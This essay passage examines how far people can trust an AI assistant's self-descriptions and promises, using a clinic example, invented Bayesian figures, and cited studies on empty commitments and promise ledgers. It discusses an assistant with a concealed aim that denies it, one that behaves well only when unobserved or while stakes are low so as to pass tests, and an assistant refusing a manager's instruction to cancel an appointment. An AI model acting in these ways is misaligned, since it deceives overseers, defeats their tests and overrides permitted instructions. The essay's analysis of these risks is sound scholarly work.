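Being reliable about one of these doesn't make an agent reliable about the others. The shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them may all have been careful to keep their promises.

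The four positions on self-knowledge allow the manager to infer different things from what he tells her.

| Position | "I'll ring them first" | "I'm making room for an urgent case" | "I cancelled because he had missed three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deed settles the intention | He has made a pledge, and his conduct will settle how much it covers | A provisional reading, which the finished act may overturn | One interpretation among several, which witnesses can correct |
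| He knows it in acting | He has made up his mind, though he may lack the power to follow through | Good evidence of what he is doing and what for | A memory of what he knew then, and weaker as time passes |
| He detects it | He has a plan, if the monitoring process works | As good as the process | Good evidence of what he wanted, poor evidence of which wish he acted on |
| He infers it | A forecast based on more evidence than she has | An informed opinion | An informed opinion, and she may have a better one |

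The four positions differ most over the present description, but each gives the manager reason to check his record before relying on the promise and the files before accepting the explanation.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose the clinic is considering buying an AI assistant to manage its appointments. The manager worries that it may have an undisclosed aim, such as favouring patients who pay for extra treatments, so she asks it. In this invented example, 10% of the assistants on the market have such an aim. Those without one deny having it 99% of the time, and those with one deny it 90% of the time.

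Out of 1,000 assistants, 900 don't have the aim, and 891 of those deny having it. The other 100 have it, and 90 of those also deny it. So 90 of the 981 denials, about 9.2%, come from assistants with the aim, and a denial barely lowers the manager's initial estimate of 10%.

An admission gives her much more information. Ten assistants with the aim admit it, and nine without it wrongly claim to have it, so an admission raises the chance that an assistant has the aim to 10 in 19, or about 53%. That is a good reason to investigate, but nearly half of these admissions are false.

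Bayes's theorem gives the general rule:

odds after = odds before × *P*(evidence | aim) ÷ *P*(evidence | no aim)

Evidence helps show whether an agent has an aim only if it is more or less likely when the agent has that aim than when it doesn't. An agent's denial is about equally likely in both cases, so it hardly changes the odds that the agent has the aim.

The manager could also run tests, for example by giving the assistant one free slot and two patients who want it. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of exposing the aim if the assistant has it, and never raises a false alarm. An assistant with the aim passes ten independent tests with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. About 11 of the 100 assistants with the aim would pass, as would all 900 without it, so ten clean results lower the probability that the assistant has the aim from 10% to about 1.2%.

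| What the manager learns | Odds multiplied by | Chance of the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% |
| The assistant denies it | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| The assistant admits it | 10 | 53% |
| Ten clean, independent tests | 0.107 | 1.2% |
| Ten clean tests that all probe the same weak spot | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| Ten clean tests that never reach the relevant situation | 1 | 10% |

The fifth row shows why the tests have to be independent. If an assistant that passes one test is certain to pass the rest, ten tests provide no more evidence than one.

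In the last row, the test patients all have the same basic plan, so no assistant can favour those who pay for extras. Assistants with and without the aim behave identically, so the chance stays at 10% after ten clean results and would stay there after a thousand. The tests would be just as useless if the assistant favoured paying patients only when it was sure nobody was testing it.

A denial could be strong evidence if it were more reliable. If assistants with the aim denied it only 10% of the time, a single denial would lower the chance that an assistant has the aim to about 1.1%, a slightly larger drop than ten clean tests would give. But the manager can't find that rate by asking assistants whether they are honest. Researchers would have to estimate it on systems whose aims they already know, usually because they instilled those aims themselves, and systems might be less likely to admit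 an aim that arose by accident.

### Acts that cannot be undone

Hegel's advice to judge people by their series of actions works well for finding out whether a receptionist is careless with the appointment diary, because the manager can apologize to the affected patients and rebook them. The advice works badly for finding out whether he would delete every patient's records on his last day, since the manager would learn this only after the records were gone.

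Ten tests that find no problem don't remove this difficulty. A 1.2% chance that an assistant favours some patients may be acceptable if the clinic can correct the diary each evening, but the same chance that it will destroy the only copy of the records probably isn't.

Carlsmith describes the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Developers can train and test an AI system only where bad behaviour would be tolerable, but they may have to rely on it where bad behaviour would be catastrophic. To check directly whether it will refuse a catastrophic option, they would have to offer it one.

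Carlsmith doesn't think this problem is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers got the moon landing right the first time it mattered. A system also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every one somebody could invent.

Carlsmith's confidence in his friend Bob is reasonable, but it rests on a general understanding of people as well as on Bob's record. Most people know a great deal about what friendship involves and how rarely friends kill each other. Nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of AI system, but developers can gather far more evidence about how a system behaves than anyone has about Bob, because they can run it through huge numbers of safe situations and vary one detail at a time. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may soon be tested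 much more extensively than people are, even people in positions of great trust.

However, fewer situations are safe to test as a system becomes more capable. A long test conversation with a staff member is harmless if the system is bad at manipulating people, but may not be if it is very good at it. Some situations are also impractical to test, such as projects that take many months.

### Starting small

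The natural answer is to let an agent build a record on acts that other people can reverse. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether it could fill a large one. The clinic could likewise let its assistant move appointments for a month, then send letters, and only then order supplies.

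Starting small can test a partner's intentions, as a trial order tests ability. *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who don't know whether they can trust each other and jointly decide how much to stake. In the most efficient arrangements, they generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time, and trustworthy partners can soon be told apart from the rest. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at the start. A research summary on Grantome, a grant database, explains that a partner with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are low. Its example is arms reduction, where countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly.

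This is a strong reply to the worry about irreversible acts, because a dishonest partner who cheats early reveals himself while little is at stake. But a patient cheat behaves well while the stakes are small, because early cheating isn't worthwhile for him. The swindler who brings an old man soup has no reason to steal the silver spoons in the first week, since he would lose the inheritance.

In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) study a patient player who meets a series of short-term partners and tells each one what she intends to do. She is either honest, and always does what she announced, or an opportunist, who does whatever she likes. They show that she can secure a high payoff from a reputation for honesty if her partners are unsure which actions are open to her at the time, but may do badly if they are sure. Since an opportunist may also earn this reputation,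 a long run of announcements that came true may show only that honesty has been in her interest. The run is still good evidence about her next announcement, as long as honesty remains in her interest.

Small acts are also a poor guide to what an agent will do in a situation that differs in kind. A record of careful small orders is direct evidence of how the assistant would handle larger ones. But it has never had anything like sole control of the patients' records, which would let it do something that nobody could reverse. Its earlier acts would not have revealed an aim that depended on this power, so the months of good conduct belong in the last row of the table of invented numbers.

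Carlsmith points out that a system's good behavior the first time developers expose it to catastrophic options can be meaningful evidence that their methods work, although each further step is a new attempt with no second chance. It is often more practical to keep later situations from differing in kind from earlier ones. If the clinic keeps a backup that the assistant can't reach, deleting the records becomes another mistake that staff can undo, and the manager has less need to know the assistant's aims.

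### Promises with nothing behind them

So far the assistant has only described its aims. It might also make a promise, such as "I'll always put patients first". Unlike a description, a promise is supposed to let the hearer hold the speaker to it.

Some systems can't keep even simple promises because they won't be running when the time comes. A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" may do nothing until the user writes again. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give that name to promises that nothing in a system's tools or set-up can carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends on the set-up when the system makes it, so an observer can detect the failure immediately.

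Tang and colleagues gave four fairly small open models 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent. Without tools or information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of their responses, either by making an empty promise or by claiming to have done something they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4%, mainly because it declined requests or asked questions instead of promising. That figure calls for some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own. When the researchers supplied the necessary tools, every model still sometimes made a promise without calling the tool needed to keep it.

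Telling the smaller models when they run and what they remember cut their failures nearly in half when they had no way to do what the user asked, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool.

A system without memory can still make a promise worth having. A man who knows he will forget by evening can set an alarm. Likewise, if a chatbot calls a scheduling tool when it promises a reminder, the reminder will arrive even though no part of the system remembers the conversation.

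A system can also keep a written ledger of its promises. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise* (2026) tests models in a simulated workplace and finds that the ledger needs a rule about who may release the agent from a promise. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise if anyone told them directly that they could, and nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated one. With such a rule, an agent could rely on its own ledger. The messages were scripted, so a real office might be harder.

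These remedies suit promises to do particular things. A scheduler can't carry out a promise like "I'll always put patients first", because it covers situations that nobody has listed. The system could copy the promise into its ledger and read it at the start of every session, but the promise would then be one more instruction, and how the system followed it would depend on the aims it already had.

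It is also unclear whom such a promise would bind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the underlying model or hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which customers can use reliably although no single machine contains it. It also reports that the philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea that this gives users a lasting conversation partner. Even if Chalmers is right, the entity that promised on Monday to put patients first may not be the one that manages the diary the next day.

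### Holding a system to its word

People who break promises can lose the trust of others, and they usually mind. According to *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn think that a speaker must be open to a similar sanction to make assertions. This requires that listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

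Butlin and Viebahn argue that chatbots fail the last condition. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to complaints, but losing credibility does it no harm, so nobody can really sanction it. If this argument works for assertions, it seems to work even better for promises, since a promise invites the hearer to hold the speaker to it.

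Tiehen makes a more sweeping argument in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, which implies that chatbots don't promise at all. He claims that language models can't understand causal relations, and so can't understand other minds, which he thinks speech acts require. But the user's rent reminder will arrive whether or not the chatbot performed a speech act in announcing it, so his conclusion matters much less to whether users can rely on the chatbot than to whether they can blame it.

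Williams and Bayne reply to such objections by comparing chatbots with toddlers. A small child who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today comes close to asserting that she went to the zoo, but doesn't quite do so. They think chatbots are similar because they have some of the abilities that assertion requires and only part of others. They quote Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who doubt that something can be partly a promise or partly an assertion. Partial assertion seems easier to accept than partial promising. A toddler's report can be informative even if she barely understands it, but a parent would be unwise to rely on her promise never to hit her brother again.

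Someone else might take responsibility for what the system says. In Philip Nickel's example, a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour is responsible for what she asks the shopkeeper for. A clinic could similarly accept responsibility for what its assistant says. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such person behind it, because nobody chose or approved its particular words. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that owners can't take on this responsibility, because one speaker owes it to one hearer. It concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

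Users can sometimes roll back a conversation with a chatbot, which they can't do with a person. *The Artificial Self* points out that an AI system can't negotiate as a human does under these conditions, because whatever it reveals by resisting can help the other side against an earlier version that remembers nothing. A user could also extract a promise by rolling back and trying different wordings until one worked. It is hard to see why a system should keep a promise obtained this way, even if it could.

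Fleig-Goldstein (2026) makes the best case for the other side in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. He thinks that language models already have real but limited commitments. He follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami in holding that a commitment is more than a tendency to behave in some way. Someone with a commitment must also be ready to accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better. Fleig-Goldstein proposes to measure commitment by making a goal harder to achieve and seeing whether the system adapts. For example, one vegan eats meat when a restaurant serves nothing else, while another holds out on a desert island until she is starving. The second has the stronger commitment if she gives way only under conditions that would also defeat the first.

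He gives the example of a user who tells a model that 3 + 3 is 7. GPT-3 would often agree, but GPT-4 kept answering 6, which he counts as a limited commitment to getting sums right. By contrast, when users asked image generators for a room without an elephant, the generators drew one, apologized, and drew another. Because the apology changed nothing, it is evidence against a commitment.

His account also helps with broken avowals. Two vegans may both eat meat on the island, one because her resolve fails and the other because she always thought survival was an exception. More willpower would change only what the first does. Suppose an assistant promises to follow the managers' instructions and then refuses to cancel a patient's appointment. If it cancels once someone reminds it of its promise and gives it a way to register an objection, its commitment was genuine but gave way under pressure.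 If it still refuses and sees nothing to correct, it may have had an exception for patients all along.

However, adapting to difficulties doesn't show what a system is ultimately committed to. The swindler would bring soup through a snowstorm, so by this measure he is strongly committed to feeding the old man, although he only wants the money.

People can therefore reasonably rely on a system's promise to do a particular thing if it has the means to do it and a good record, whether or not the promise binds it as it would a person. If the clinic's assistant fails to ring a patient, the clinic can take responsibility and put it right. But the clinic can't make "I'll always put patients first" true by taking responsibility for it. The manager should treat that statement as a description of the assistant's present aims, and ask whether the assistant would have said the same if its aims had been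 different.
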